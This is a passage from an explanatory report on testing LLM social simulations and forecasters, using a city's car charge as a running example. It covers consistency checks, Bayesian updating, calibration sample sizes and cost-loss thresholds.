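Simulated voters probably do worst on newer or less prominent questions. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, which Morris, Leff and Enns published through Verasight, reports four experiments with common commercial methods. A digital-twin system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval rating and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress, but it was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Using newer models or combining several didn't help.

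Pollsters constantly ask about Trump's approval, so a model can be accurate by repeating what it has read, much as some forecasting systems stay close to the market price. A model probably has less to repeat about the official's city, because few people will have polled residents about a charge that doesn't exist yet.

### Advisers, governments and wars

Governments decide in groups, and a group can behave differently from its average member. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared simulated groups with human ones in three foreign-policy experiments from 2022. The human participants either decided alone, discussed the problem as equals in an online chatroom, or advised a leader who made the decision. One experiment tested whether people choose a riskier response to an epidemic when they read about lives lost instead of lives saved.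 Another tested whether deaths make a military incident seem more deliberate, and the third tested whether people think less of a proposal when it comes from an adversary.

Zhu and colleagues gave each member of a simulated group a separate copy of GPT-4o and a personality taken from the original survey. In five of six group comparisons, the simulated effect had the same direction as the human one. Coin tosses would match at least five of the six directions about 11 percent of the time, so this is modest evidence. The human results had been public since 2022, before GPT-4o's training cutoff, so they may have been in its training data.

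The simulated groups also reached their decisions differently from real ones. In two of the three experiments, their members agreed with each other more than real members did. In the experiment about the military incident, a few words in the scenario made the simulated advisers more cautious. They focused on the phrase "without further information" and asked for more facts, which made them pay less attention to the deaths.

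The simulations also failed to show who would react most strongly. Zhu and colleagues checked 108 combinations of an experiment and a personal characteristic, such as a political attitude. Real people's reactions differed by characteristic in six of them. The simulation missed all six and produced 11 differences that didn't exist among real people. It still agreed with the human results 84 percent of the time, because most combinations showed no difference. Always answering "no difference" would have been right 94 percent of the time.

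These human groups were survey participants, so a wargame with experienced officials would be a closer comparison for a tool like SAGE, in which chatbots fill the seats of a National Security Council. Several human teams would need to play the same game, because human teams can also make different choices. The chatbots would pass if they differed from the human teams no more than the teams differed from each other. Passing would show that the chatbots play the game like people do, but it would be weaker evidence about what a government would do in a real crisis.

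Replaying a historical war is a weak test of whether models can simulate real decisions, because their training data includes accounts of how the war ended. If models playing the governments of 1914 make moves that lead to a European war by August, the result can't be treated as more than a retelling of a known outcome until someone shows that the models weren't relying on memory.

Adding crises that ended peacefully, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, would reveal whether the agents always go to war, but not whether they are recalling the outcome, since the models' training data covers that crisis too. The official would learn more by changing an important fact. If nobody assassinates the heir to the Austrian throne and the agents still declare war on the historical dates, they are probably repeating the history in their training data. If they stay at peace, nobody can check whether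 that would have happened. The official can test predictions only on new crises, and few of those turn into wars.

### Is it enough to look believable?

Many researchers have relied on the much easier test of whether simulated behaviour looks human. *Generative Agents* (2023) made this approach popular with Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants remember events, make plans and talk to each other. In the evaluation, 100 people watched a replay of one inhabitant's life, then compared answers to questions such as how the inhabitant would react to a burning breakfast. Four versions of the software wrote some of the answers, and a person wrote others.

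This was a reasonable test for that project because it aimed to produce believable behaviour. But other researchers have used similar evidence for broader claims. A 2025 review by Larooij and Törnberg covered 35 studies of LLM social simulations. Believability was the main check in 22 of them, according to *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026).

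Believability is much the same as plausibility, so it can't show whether real retailers would sue. A reader might find it just as believable that the retailers would complain for a month and then give up.

Zhao and colleagues also point out that researchers often mistake evidence that each agent works well for evidence that the simulation as a whole does. A hundred agents that each remember what they did yesterday can still produce a protest movement unlike any real one.

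Some projects use stricter checks. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) bases its agents on real survey respondents, gives them only date-stamped news, and compares its forecasts with the official consumer-confidence figures. This comparison reveals a wrong forecast even if every agent sounds convincing.

### How it could happen and how it does happen

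Zhao and colleagues propose a Mechanism Plausibility Scale, which classifies simulations by how much they can explain. A *mechanism* here means the parts of a system and the interactions between them that produce an outcome. For the car charge, the levels might look like this:

| Level | What the modeller adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A working simulation | Models play residents, shopkeepers and councillors, and the official watches. |
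| 1 | A defined outcome that the simulation can produce | A protest by at least 100 people breaks out within six months. |
| 2 | A hypothesis about how the outcome arises, and what each part of the simulation stands for | Shops lose sales, and the retailers' association turns their complaints into a protest. |
| 3 | Evidence that could have contradicted the hypothesis | Protests shrink when the official removes the association from the simulation, and real cities without one have had smaller protests. |

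A level 1 simulation shows only that the outcome can occur in the simulation. A level 2 simulation offers one way the outcome could arise in a real city, and level 3 evidence starts to show whether it does arise that way. Zhao and colleagues quote a philosopher's example of the difference. People can multiply numbers correctly using two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, but this doesn't show how most people multiply.

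The distinction matters most when the official wants to change something. The simulated shopkeepers may protest because their instructions describe them as angry. Halving the charge would then leave the protests just as large, and the official might wrongly conclude that the charge doesn't matter. Zhao and colleagues therefore argue that a level 1 simulation can't be a guide to untried policies.

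We can sometimes trust a forecast without knowing how the model made it. GPT-4 predicted the direction of many new survey experiments, though no one knew how it did so, and a good record on one type of intervention is a reason to trust the next forecast of the same type. Zhao and colleagues accept this for situations that people can test. The mechanism matters more when people can't test the situation, as with a city's first charge on cars.

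The scale can also be lenient. A modeller can reach level 3 with only a little relevant evidence, because each field decides how much is enough. Someone who based the shopkeepers' incomes on census data might claim level 3 without any evidence about how shopkeepers behave.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of these simulations know about most of the flaws and think researchers can reduce them. In July 2025, one of them, Anthis, said that another year of work could bring substantial improvements (Stanford University, 2025). Park and colleagues have since shown that better information about people roughly halves most of the distortions they measured, though none disappeared. But Ratto's and Pew's results from late 2026 show that simulations with ordinary methods still fail in familiar ways.

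Training on real behaviour seems to help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. Their best model's predictions for completely new studies matched the distribution of people's answers 36 percent more closely. Park and colleagues' trained model was the most accurate of their methods on the survey, at 75.2 percent, and had the smallest distortions overall, but it still failed on the economic games.

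Another reply is that simulated people can be used alongside real ones. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, study ways of combining the two. In the simplest version, a city simulates 10,000 residents reading a leaflet, and their support for the charge rises by 8 points. The city also shows the leaflet to a random half of 400 real residents, and support is 3 points higher in that half. In simulations of the same 400 people, the difference is 7 points. The simulation was 4 points too high for these 400 people, so the corrected estimate for everyone is 8 − 4 = 4 points.

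This removes a constant error, but it improves on the 400 real answers only if the simulation contains extra information about the other residents. In Zhu and colleagues' individual experiments, the gain was tiny. With a quarter of the human results, the best combined method had an average error of 0.085, compared with 0.086 for the human results alone. When the human sample was unrepresentative, a similar correction reduced the error in 40.7 percent of trials but increased it on average.

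Combining forecasts may be more useful before anyone has collected human answers. Bickley reports that averaging human forecasts of survey experiments with the model's was more accurate than using either alone. A city with ten possible leaflets and money to test two could combine rankings from a model and its own staff, then test the top two on real residents.

The defence is weakest when researchers generalise from a few successes. *Validating language models as study participants* criticises papers that reproduce some human results and then argue that models can stand in for people throughout the same field. A model may predict how Americans respond to leaflets but fail to predict what a retailers' association will do, because an association has a budget, a lawyer and members who disagree. The official could test this on 30 associations that decided, after the model's training cutoff, whether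 to sue over a local policy. The model would play each association using only what its members knew at the time, and the official would compare its accuracy with that of always predicting no lawsuit.

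## What can be checked before the outcome is known?

The council may have to vote on the car charge before the official can score any forecast about it, but some errors can be found sooner. If a model's probabilities contradict each other, or change when the official rewords a question, at least one of them must be wrong. Testing for such errors takes little time or money, but a model can pass every test and still give inaccurate forecasts about the city.

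### A bet the forecaster must lose

The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100 percent. Two events together can't be more likely than either one alone, which is the rule people break in the conjunction fallacy. The probability of both events must also equal the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. If a lawsuit has a 30 percent chance, and a cut in the charge has a 50 percent chance once there is a lawsuit, the chance of both is 15 percent.

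Suppose the official asks a model two separate questions. The model gives a 25 percent chance of a cut within 18 months, and a 30 percent chance of both a lawsuit and a cut. Suppose also that each probability is the price of a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. A bettor can buy the "cut" ticket from the model for 25 cents and sell it the "lawsuit and cut" ticket for 30 cents, starting 5 cents ahead.

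| What happens | Bettor collects | Bettor pays out | Bettor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | $0 | $0 | $0.05 |
| A cut without a lawsuit | $1 | $0 | $1.05 |
| A lawsuit and a cut | $1 | $1 | $0.05 |

The model loses money in every case. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that forecasts avoid such a sure loss exactly when a single probability distribution could have produced all of them. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) scores forecasts by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. Here the score is 2.5 cents, because the two tickets put two dollars at stake.

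The contradiction doesn't show which probability is wrong. The official could change both to 27.5 percent, which would lower their combined Brier score whether or not there is a cut. But if there is no cut, the combined score falls by only 0.00125, and one forecast scores slightly worse than before.

A story with many linked events allows more checks. The official could ask the model for the probability of each of the six steps given the earlier ones, then for the probability of the whole story. If the model gives 80 percent for every step, it should give about 26 percent for the story. Counts from repeated runs always pass these checks, just as they always satisfy the conjunction rule, so passing is no evidence in their favour.

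### Do consistent forecasters forecast better?

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether consistency predicts accuracy. They collected 242 questions from forecasting sites and had an LLM write others from news articles. GPT-4o then combined the questions into logically related groups, such as whether each of two events will happen, whether both will, and whether at least one will. An LLM rejected groups with faulty logic and rated how relevant the paired questions were to each other, to avoid combinations such as whether SpaceX will reach a certain value given that Sri Lanka grows more rice.

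About a dozen forecasters, built on models from 2024, answered every question separately. The researchers compared the size of each forecaster's contradictions with its Brier score. A correlation near 1 means that the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate:

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities multiply correctly | 0.92 | 0.71 |
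| "A and B" fits the probabilities of A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100 percent | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| A reworded question gets the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| "A or B" fits the probabilities of A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 |

The 0.92 correlation was the highest of 40, so it was probably partly due to luck, but the same check also did well on the second set of questions. More capable models also tend to do better at both tasks. Error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with Brier scores at 0.55 on the first set and 0.38 on the second.

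Some checks reveal little, perhaps partly because they are easy to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster who always says 50 percent passes the tests of opposites and rewording, but fails the multiplication test by giving 50 percent for two events both happening when the other answers imply 25 percent.

Optimizing for consistency also worked poorly. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to pass one consistency check, the forecasts improved on that check but not reliably on the others or in accuracy.

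Newer models still contradict themselves. Yuan and colleagues gave related questions separately to their GPT-5.1 forecaster with a news search. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite typically missed 100 percent by about 22 points. When the questions listed every possible outcome, the total typically missed by about 47 points. (Both figures are root mean squares, which give extra weight to large misses.)

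Changing the forecasts as little as possible to remove the contradictions improved the Brier score by 2.8 percent. An LLM without special training also made the forecasts perfectly consistent, but it worsened the score by 4 percent. Averaging ten runs improved the score by 6.6 percent but left about half of the inconsistency. Because the study used only one forecaster, it can't show whether the most consistent of the newer models are also the most accurate.

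Training a model to forecast can make it more consistent as a side effect. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training on outcomes reduced a small model's contradictions by 15 percent overall and by 75 percent on "A and B" questions, but its answers about events and their opposites became less consistent.

### Should anyone be able to predict the next forecast?

In the earlier example, the official's 20 percent forecast for a cut would rise to 56 percent after an early lawsuit and fall to 12 percent without one. The lawsuit had an 18 percent chance, so the expected later forecast was 0.18 × 56 + 0.82 × 12, or about 20 percent, which matches the current forecast. If the official expected the forecast to be higher in three months, it should have been higher from the start.

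Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a *martingale*. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used it to test models while they reasoned. GPT-4o read each step of a model's reasoning and rated the probability it expressed. The researchers then fitted the line

change in probability = a + M × earlier probability.

For a good forecaster, M should be zero. When models reasoned step by step, it was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. On forecasting questions M averaged 0.037, so the gap between a forecast that started at 80 percent and one that started at 30 percent grew by about 2 points per step. The reasoning tended to reinforce the models' initial forecasts. When two copies of a model debated the question, M was not clearly different from zero in any of the 18 forecasting results.

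Setups with larger values of M had worse Brier scores. But even those with an M near zero scored only slightly better than always forecasting 50 percent, so this relationship may not hold for the much better forecasters of 2026. Models can also make the opposite error. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied the martingale test to reasoning models searching for the best biological design, and found that the first results replaced most of the models' initial beliefs.

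A forecaster who never changes a forecast also gets an M of zero, so the official needs a second test to check whether evidence moves the forecast by the right amount.

### How far should new evidence move a forecast?

Bayes' rule determines how much a forecast should change in response to new evidence. Under this rule, the official's forecast of a cut rose from 20 to 56 percent because a lawsuit seemed five times as likely with a cut as without one.

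*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) compared models' updates with those implied by their own probabilities. For example, it measured how much a model raised the probability that a speaker's favourite author was Jane Austen after the speaker expressed a taste for social observers. Larger models followed Bayes' theorem more closely, but all of them updated too little. In log odds, the best model's updates were 48 percent as large as they should have been. At that rate, the official's forecast would rise from 20 to only 35 percent. The models had at most about 14 billion parameters and had not been trained as chatbots, so these figures may not apply to current systems.

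Responses to real news are harder to test because nobody knows the right update. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) used changes in Metaculus crowd forecasts as the standard. Given one news item, small models changed their forecasts in the same direction as the crowd, or left them unchanged when the crowd did, in only 22 to 35 percent of cases. Asking them directly whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all raised the best result to 49 percent. Adding all the earlier news made the larger models' results worse. The crowd is an imperfect standard, since it may have reacted to different news.

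Updating may also get worse over time. In the games studied in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models' beliefs about their opponents moved further from Bayes' rule as play went on. This could affect simulations in which models play the mayor and the retailers over many rounds.

Making an LLM forecaster apply Bayes' rule doesn't reliably make its forecasts more accurate. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* compared explicit Bayesian calculations with letting the LLM revise its probability by judgment, and the calculations were less accurate. Bayes' rule needs an estimate of how strongly each piece of evidence points to an outcome. In this test an LLM also made those estimates, and if they are wrong, a correct calculation still gives the wrong probability.

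### Stress tests for a story

The official can also change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the forecast moves. Researchers have studied rewording the most. In the study by Paleka and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of 2024, gave clearly different probabilities to two wordings of the same question for 56 percent of the questions from forecasting sites. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine models on questions in fields such as law and medicine, and found that high accuracy on each wording didn't guarantee stable answers. A model could answer 80 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly with either wording and still change its answer on 40 percent of them, if it never got the same question wrong in both wordings.

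Removing vivid details is another option. *Framing Matters* (2026) found that vivid narration changed small models' decisions little more than an ordinary paraphrase did, while wording that appealed to values changed them much more. However, the models chose between two actions rather than making forecasts. The result also concerns only the models' own answers, so a human reader may still find the vivid version more convincing.

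Reversing a question is useful because logic determines how the two answers should relate. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) tests models this way on moral proposals and their opposites. Nobody can consistently support both a proposal and its opposite, whereas different answers to two paraphrases aren't always errors, because the paraphrases might differ slightly in meaning.

To check a whole simulation, the official could reverse the premise and ask what happens if the council rejects the charge. If the simulated shopkeepers still protest that the charge is driving away customers, the story doesn't depend on the council's decision. The models in the epidemic simulator passed a basic test of this kind when they lowered their forecasts after being given information about the vaccine. But a simulation can respond to the premise and still get the size of the effect wrong.

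The official might also ask for an equally convincing story in which the council keeps the charge. None of these studies tests this method, so it is a suggestion rather than an established practice. If the second story is just as good, the quality of the first is no reason to expect a cut. The two endings aren't necessarily equally likely, because a skilled writer can make an improbable ending convincing. A stricter test would be to give each story to a fresh copy of the model and ask for the probability of a cut. If the answers are 70 percent after one story and 30 percent after the other, the stories are influencing the forecast, and the official should check whether they contain different facts or only different endings.

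### Allowed, typical and calibrated

Some errors break the rules of the system being simulated. A court can't rule on a case before anyone files it. If 82,000 cars a day each pay a $10 charge, the charge raises $820,000 a day, so a story that puts the figure at $1.2 million contains an error. A program can check thousands of runs for such errors.

Checking that simulated scenarios obey fixed rules reveals little about whether their probabilities are calibrated, as the calibration errors in *Learning and Structurally Validating Simulation Scenario Continuations in Dynamic Graph Systems* showed. The researchers trained a generative model, not an LLM, on simulated networks of power, communications and repair services. They had the model continue each network's history many times, then checked the continuations against the rules.

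In the simpler, nine-part network, 99.7 percent of the continuations obeyed the rules, so deleting the rest could hardly reduce the large calibration error mentioned earlier. In a 15-part network, 15.6 percent of the continuations broke a rule, but after deleting them, the model's probabilities were still off by about 7 percentage points on average.

Nearly all the violations in the larger network involved dependencies between its parts. Each value looked normal alone, but a service might be running better than the systems it depended on would allow. A continuation can be typical of what a model has learned and still break the rules. The nine-part network shows that a set of continuations can also be badly calibrated even if it obeys the rules. Checking against the rules also misses violations of any rule that was left out, such as a law that the official has forgotten.

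### Are good reasons a good sign?

A forecast usually comes with an explanation, and a reader may trust a forecast more if its explanation is good. The best evidence that explanations contain something useful comes from Yuan and colleagues, who trained a second model to reconcile contradictory forecasts from a GPT-5.1 forecaster. The second model improved the Brier score by 9.3 percent when it was given the forecaster's written explanations, compared with 2.7 percent when it wasn't.

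The explanations included facts from the news search, and the second model could combine facts from different questions. This shows that the information in the explanations was useful, but it doesn't show that a better-written explanation means a better forecast. An official should therefore look for a fact in the explanation that would change the probability, such as a filing deadline, and check whether it is true.

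*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes useful revisions during research, such as checking whether the evidence meets the rules for settling the question and replacing a general assumption with information about the specific event. On ForecastBench questions, one system's average Brier score improved from 0.200 to 0.160 between its first and last recorded forecasts. An official could look for similar corrections in an explanation, though these averages don't show that explanations with more corrections are more accurate.

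Model graders can do some narrow tasks well. Yuan and colleagues had an LLM check whether sets of generated questions had the intended logical relationship, and people who reviewed 150 of the sets it approved found no mistakes. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-4o's ratings of how confident a text sounded correlated with those of two human raters at 0.88 and 0.72. But even an accurate rating of how confident a scenario sounds doesn't measure whether the confidence is justified.

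Graders may also respond to style. He et al. cite research in which model judges favoured long answers and positive language. In the probability puzzles described earlier, a wrong answer misled models more when it came with an explanation written by another model.

The official could separate the effect of style from that of accuracy by using scenarios about events whose outcomes are now known, provided that the grader's training data ended before they occurred. Some scenarios would have the right ending and others the wrong one. An editor would write a polished and a plain version of each without changing any facts. If the polished versions get higher marks whatever the ending, the grader is responding to style. If scenarios with the right ending get higher marks in both versions, the grader can detect something about accuracy. The test needs many unrelated events because a grader could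 easily guess a few endings correctly.

### Consistent and wrong

Suppose a forecaster gives every city with a new charge a 90 percent chance of a lawsuit. If there is a lawsuit, it gives a cut an 80 percent chance, and if there isn't, a 10 percent chance. The chance of both a lawsuit and a cut is then 72 percent, and the overall chance of a cut is 73 percent. These numbers satisfy every rule of probability, so no bettor can guarantee a profit against the forecaster. If a lawsuit is filed, the forecaster raises the chance of a cut from 73 to 80 percent, as Bayes' rule requires. Before it learns whether there is a lawsuit, the expected value of its later forecast is 73 percent, the same as its current one. The forecaster also gives the same answers however the official words the questions, and its explanations are excellent.

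Now suppose 100 cities introduce a charge. Retailers sue in 10 of them, and 15 councils cut the charge, 5 of them in cities with a lawsuit. The table compares this forecaster with the model that lost money to the bettor, assuming that it gives every city a 30 percent chance of a lawsuit and repeats its two earlier answers:

| Event | Cities where it happened | Consistent forecaster | Brier score | Inconsistent model | Brier score |
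|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | 10 | 90% | 0.73 | 30% | 0.13 |
| Cut | 15 | 73% | 0.46 | 25% | 0.14 |
| Lawsuit and cut | 5 | 72% | 0.50 | 30% | 0.11 |

The inconsistent model would lose at least 5 cents to the bettor in every city, but its forecasts are far more accurate on all three questions.

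## How much testing is enough to act on a simulation?

A forecaster's probabilities can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. Only comparing them with outcomes can show this, and outcomes arrive slowly, so the official has to decide how many outcomes to wait for before the council acts on a simulation.

### Eighty percent or sixty-five?

Suppose a model has given many claims an 80 percent probability, but the official suspects that only 65 percent of such claims come true. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent chance of rejecting the 80 percent figure when it is right. They also usually want an 80 percent chance of rejecting it if the true rate is 65 percent, which is called the test's power.

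If the true rate is 80 percent, the share of n claims that come true varies around 0.80 with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / n), or 0.400/√n. If the true rate is 65 percent, the share varies around 0.65 with a standard deviation of √(0.65 × 0.35 / n), or 0.477/√n.

On a bell curve, 95 percent of results lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the middle, so the official rejects the 80 percent if the share is further away than that. To catch a true rate of 65 percent four times in five, the lower cut-off must be 0.84 standard deviations above 0.65. Both conditions hold when

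0.80 − 1.96 × 0.400/√n = 0.65 + 0.84 × 0.477/√n.

This gives √n = 1.185 / 0.15 = 7.9, so the official needs about 62 claims. The cut-off is 70 percent, so the model fails if 43 or fewer of the 62 claims come true. It also fails if 56 or more come true, because that means its predictions were underconfident.

Passing doesn't prove the 80 percent is right. If 50 of the 62 claims come true, the underlying rate could easily be anywhere from 69 to 89 percent.

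### Ten claims from one story

The calculation assumes the claims are independent, but claims from one story tend to come true or fail together. If the council delays the charge by six months, the forecasts for traffic, protests and lawsuits may all fail.

Suppose a story contains m claims, each with variance v, and any two have a correlation of r. The variance of the number that come true is

mv + m(m − 1)rv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)r].

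If the claims were independent, their variance would be mv. The official must therefore multiply the sample size by the part in square brackets, which statisticians call the *design effect*. With ten claims per story and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the official needs 62 × 3.7, or about 230 claims, from 23 stories.

| True rate of claims stated at 80 percent | Independent claims needed | Claims needed with ten per story |
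|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 | 60 |
| 65% | 62 | 230 |
| 75% | 530 | 1,950 |

Extracting more claims from each story helps very little. At this correlation, ten claims from one story provide as much information as 2.7 independent claims, and a thousand would provide only as much as 3.3. The official would need at least 19 stories, however many claims each contained.

The 0.3 is an assumption, and the official can replace it with an estimate once enough stories have resolved. Stories about different cities can also share a cause, such as a recession, in which case even 230 claims are too few.

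### Winning with one lucky guess

A shared cause can also put a bad forecaster at the top of a ranking. Paleka and colleagues show this with an example in which someone secretly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, every later toss has a two-thirds chance of heads, and if it lands tails, the chance is one third. An honest forecaster who hasn't seen the secret toss gives each later toss a 50 percent chance of heads. One gambler always says two thirds, and another always says one third.

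The gambler who guessed the secret toss correctly averages a log score of 0.64 (lower is better), the honest forecaster 0.69 and the other gambler 0.87. After enough tosses, one of the gamblers will almost certainly have the best score. But before the secret toss, each gambler's expected score was about 0.75, worse than the honest forecaster's.

In forecasts about a city, the secret coin might be a national election, and one correct guess could improve hundreds of answers. A scenario lends itself to this kind of bet because it follows one course of events from beginning to end. Paleka and colleagues think it is unclear whether current LLM forecasters bet this way, since the models' answers often contradict each other.

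Their remedy is to test forecasters over several separate periods. Both the forecast dates and the outcome dates have to change, so that the same election is still undecided in only one period. With ten periods and a new secret coin in each, a gambler would need at least eight correct guesses to beat the honest forecaster, and the chance of guessing that many is about 5 percent. But if 20 gamblers guess independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about two in three. An official who picks the best of 20 models should therefore test the winner again on new periods.

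### When does an error change the decision?

The council may not need a very accurate probability. Suppose a court could strike down the charge because the consultation was rushed, and losing in court would cost the council $10 million. Repeating the consultation would cost $2 million and remove that risk. If the council does nothing, its expected loss is the probability of losing in court times $10 million, so repeating the consultation is cheaper on average when that probability is above 2/10, or 20 percent.

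This is the *cost-loss rule*. For a precaution that costs C and prevents a loss of L, the threshold is C/L. Meteorologists have used it since at least the 1960s to work out what a forecast is worth.

An error matters only if it puts the forecast on the wrong side of the threshold. If the forecast is 80 percent and the true probability is 65 percent, the council should repeat the consultation either way, so the error that took 62 claims to detect doesn't change the decision. But if the forecast is 25 percent and the true probability is 15 percent, the council spends $2 million to avoid an expected loss of $1.5 million.

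The official should therefore test the model's forecasts near the threshold. By the same formula, it takes about 64 independent claims to tell a stated 30 percent from a true rate of 15 percent. Claims stated at 80 percent can't replace them, because a model may be well calibrated at one level and badly at another.

The rule also depends on the precaution working. If a new consultation would prevent only half of the defeats in court, the threshold doubles to 40 percent. The estimate of half is a forecast of the consultation's effect, which is harder to test than a forecast of defeat.

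Some simulations produce only a warning or no warning. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives the condition for such warnings to be better on average than never taking the precaution. If H is the share of events that follow a warning, F is the share of non-events that do, and s is the base rate, then

H / F > [C / (L − C)] × [(1 − s) / s].

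If courts strike down 10 percent of charges, the right-hand side is 0.25 × 9 = 2.25. The model's warning rate for charges that fail in court would have to be more than 2.25 times its warning rate for charges that survive.

A policy that minimises the average loss can still leave a user exposed to a ruinous one. Stephenson considers a month of daily forecasts of a hazard that occurs on one day in 30, when a precaution costs a tenth of the loss. A user minimises the average loss by accepting false alarms on 8 percent of the safe days, which catches just under half of the events. Minimising the loss in a very bad month requires accepting false alarms on 23 percent of the safe days, which catches about three quarters of the events. Similarly, a council that couldn't survive a $10 million loss might repeat the consultation at a probability well below 20 percent.

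### When a scenario needs no probability

If a precaution is cheap enough, the council hardly needs a forecast. A $10,000 legal review of the consultation pays for itself if it has more than a 0.1 percent chance of preventing the $10 million loss. A scenario in which retailers sue over the consultation is therefore reason enough to order the review, even if nobody knows how likely the lawsuit is. This works for a few precautions, but a thousand at that price would cost as much as the loss, so the official would need probabilities to choose between them.

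A simulation also needs no probabilities if its purpose is to make people notice what they have overlooked. In the university project described earlier, Li and colleagues found that mistakes in their early simulations prompted the emergency team to raise points that hadn't come up in interviews. When every simulated student moved at the same speed, one specialist asked about people with disabilities, who might need an exit with a ramp. Another pointed out that each graduate would probably bring at least two relatives. The team could check these points without trusting the simulation.

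### From short questions to long ones

The hardest step is generalizing from the questions the official has scored to the ones the council cares about. A model may have a good record of predicting lawsuits within three months, while the council wants to know about the next ten years.

Arithmetic can extend a short forecast to a longer period. If the chance of a lawsuit is 2 percent in any month and the months are independent, the chance of at least one over 18 months is 1 − 0.98¹⁸, or about 30 percent. But this assumes that the monthly risk stays the same, and the risk may jump when an election approaches. A good record on one-month forecasts supports the 2 percent figure but doesn't test that assumption.

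Very few researchers have scored forecasts over decades. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. One set was about which countries would openly become nuclear powers, and the other was about which borders would change. Specialists did better than other forecasters on nuclear powers, with an average Brier score of 0.034 compared with 0.057, but had no advantage on borders, with 0.097 compared with 0.092. Errors grew about 2.5 times as fast with time for borders as for nuclear weapons.

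This suggests that an advantage on short questions may indicate lasting accuracy, but the comparison covers only two subjects. The nuclear result depends on just three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The main comparison treated 126 combinations of country, starting year and period as separate cases, although Pakistan's 1998 tests settled five of them, so those five were correlated claims. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were small and the forecasters rushed, and they present the study as a reason for further research.

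Other evidence gives less reason to expect skill to carry over. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), a model trained for the task outscored GLM-5.3 on short-range questions, 56.4 to 48.9, but trailed it on long-range questions, 52.3 to 57.4. Someone who chose between them by short-range score would have picked the worse long-range forecaster.

The organizers of the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity tried to use short-range accuracy to judge very long-range forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on risks by 2100. The accurate forecasters may still be better judges of those risks. But they agree with each other no more than with the other participants, so their record doesn't yet show whose estimates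 to believe.

Skill may not carry over between subjects either. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a count in which 3,220 of ForecastBench's 6,402 questions came from a single conflict database and followed two templates. A good score on ForecastBench is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict what local councils will do. Backtests can't easily cover longer periods, because developers now release models soon after their training cutoffs, which leaves only a short period of events to test them on.

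The official can rely less on the model's untested skill by checking whether the decision would be the same without its forecast. If the model gives a 35 percent chance of a defeat in court and the estimate from comparable cities is 25 percent, both are above the 20 percent threshold, and the council should repeat the consultation either way. If the estimate from comparable cities is 10 percent, the decision depends on the model, and the model's record on short questions is a poor reason to rely on it.

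### Trust earned at a graduation ceremony

The university's emergency team also had to go beyond the available evidence. Li and colleagues first showed the team a simulation of how rumours spread online during a lockdown. The team doubted that anyone could check it, partly because important messages might have passed through private channels. The researchers then switched to simulating the graduation ceremony, an annual event they could watch.

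The later version matched the routine exit, which took about 20 minutes, and one official said this gave the team "some baseline trust." The team then used the simulation to explore storms and bomb threats, and changed its standard procedures. Coordinators now learn to guide both nearby and distant groups when a threat is confined to one place, and the procedures differ by type of emergency. Li and colleagues call this a "trust bootstrap."

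Some of that trust was reasonable, because a routine exit tests the stadium's layout and the places where crowds get stuck, which matter in any evacuation. It doesn't test how people behave when they are afraid or receive conflicting instructions, which is largely what the LLM was included to simulate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they never observed a real emergency and didn't test whether the changes made anyone safer.

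The match with the ceremony is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had already used that ceremony to revise the simulation. They watched the crowd in May 2025, saw that relatives caused the worst congestion, and added relatives to the simulation before comparing the two. A better test would have been to leave the simulation unchanged and use it to predict the next year's exit before it happened.

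The team acted more cautiously than its trust in the simulation would suggest. Training volunteers differently is cheap and easy to reverse, and the proposed new exit went to a formal review. The simulation's finding that moving the coordinators made little difference is riskier to act on. If the team concluded that the coordinators' positions don't matter, it would be relying on the simulation's unchecked account of how frightened people respond to guidance.

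### What should come before a simulation is used?

Luo and colleagues want stricter conditions. Their example is a simulation of a crowd at a large event, which planners could use to find weak points and an attacker could use to cause more harm. They reject ordinary accuracy tests for simulated policies because nobody observes the counterfactual, and they argue that technical skill alone can't stop a harmful result from reaching policymakers.

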